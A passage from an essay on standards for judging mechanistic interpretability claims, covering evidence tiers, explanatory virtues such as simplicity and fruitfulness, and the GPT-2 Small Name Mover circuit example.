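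Lan and colleagues instead want minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge, and would avoid exact thresholds where past studies show that the right value varies from case to case. This is sensible for a young field, but it makes grades less consistent and therefore less useful. Hu and colleagues go further and prefer five principles that researchers apply repeatedly, rather than a static checklist. For example, evidence about how components work together may show that attention heads were the wrong unit of analysis. Researchers would then need to rethink the grade for a claim about heads, not just raise or lower it.

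### What tiers and single scores leave out

The site argues against single scores in its Design Principles. A circuit with excellent internal evidence and no external evidence can get the same score as one with moderate amounts of both. Tiers also lose information. A claim that lacks only specificity and one that lacks everything beyond necessity are both "Causally suggestive", although the first needs one more experiment and the second may need years of work.

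The full verdict statement addresses this by listing what is satisfied, partial and open. The list gives most of the information, and the tier is a label for readers who won't study it. The tier also doesn't tell readers how probable a claim is. Two "Triangulated" claims could have very different chances of being true, depending on how plausible they were beforehand and how often the methods give false positives. Readers deciding whether to rely on a claim need those false positive rates, but none of the tiers requires researchers to estimate them.

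### Simplicity and scope

Two explanations can also pass the same tests and differ in quality. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, describes how Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) gave explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but were inconsistent with each other. According to Lan and colleagues, a third study later found that each was partly right and that differences in method had made them hard to compare.

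Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between explanations by their "virtues", which they consider signs of truth. One is simplicity, which can mean few entities, a short description or a short program. Another is fruitfulness, or success on data that played no part in forming the explanation. Unification is the ability to connect observations that would otherwise be separate. They also want explanations to be hard to vary, so that any small change makes them worse. They define this as a local maximum of

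log P(data | explanation) − complexity of the explanation.

On ordinary sentences, the simpler circuit without the Backup Name Movers matches the full model at least as well as the circuit with them, so the formula would favour leaving them out. If the data include runs in which researchers disabled the main Name Movers, the backups explain why performance barely fell, and the formula might favour keeping them. The preferred circuit therefore depends on whether the explanation should cover only the model's ordinary behaviour or also its response to damage. None of the site's tiers covers this choice directly.

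A simpler explanation can still be false. Lan and colleagues warn researchers against expecting elegant algorithms, since a model tends to learn whatever heuristic improves its predictions. Simplicity is still needed to exclude useless explanations, because a printout of every weight in GPT-2 Small predicts the model's behavior perfectly without explaining it. But when two explanations are both compact, an experiment for which they predict different results is a more reliable way to choose between them than simplicity.

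### Usefulness instead of a verdict

Some researchers would judge interpretability by what it lets people do. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts Neel Nanda's pragmatic approach with Leo Gao's ambitious one. Nanda wants to work on real models and measure progress by empirical feedback, even if understanding remains partial. Gao wants to find circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, hoping that deeper understanding will still apply when models change. The essay argues that the dispute continues because the field has not agreed on what counts as success.

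Pragmatists see no need for a verdict on a model's mechanism if a method reliably steers the model or detects a fault. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define "reliably". A benchmark may omit the cases that matter after deployment, so researchers also need standards for testing usefulness. This is true, but it supports good behavioural testing more than it supports grading mechanisms.

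Success on a task can be poor evidence for the explanation behind it. For example, researchers can edit a fact in a layer where causal tracing doesn't locate it. A correct explanation of a small circuit may also have no practical use.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat practical usefulness as one form of fruitfulness, so it is only part of the evidence for an explanation. If the account of the Name Movers let a researcher predict which names GPT-2 Small would confuse in ordinary news articles, that success would support the account. A researcher who only wanted to reduce the errors might do just as well by fine-tuning the model on similar sentences, without needing to know whether the account is correct.
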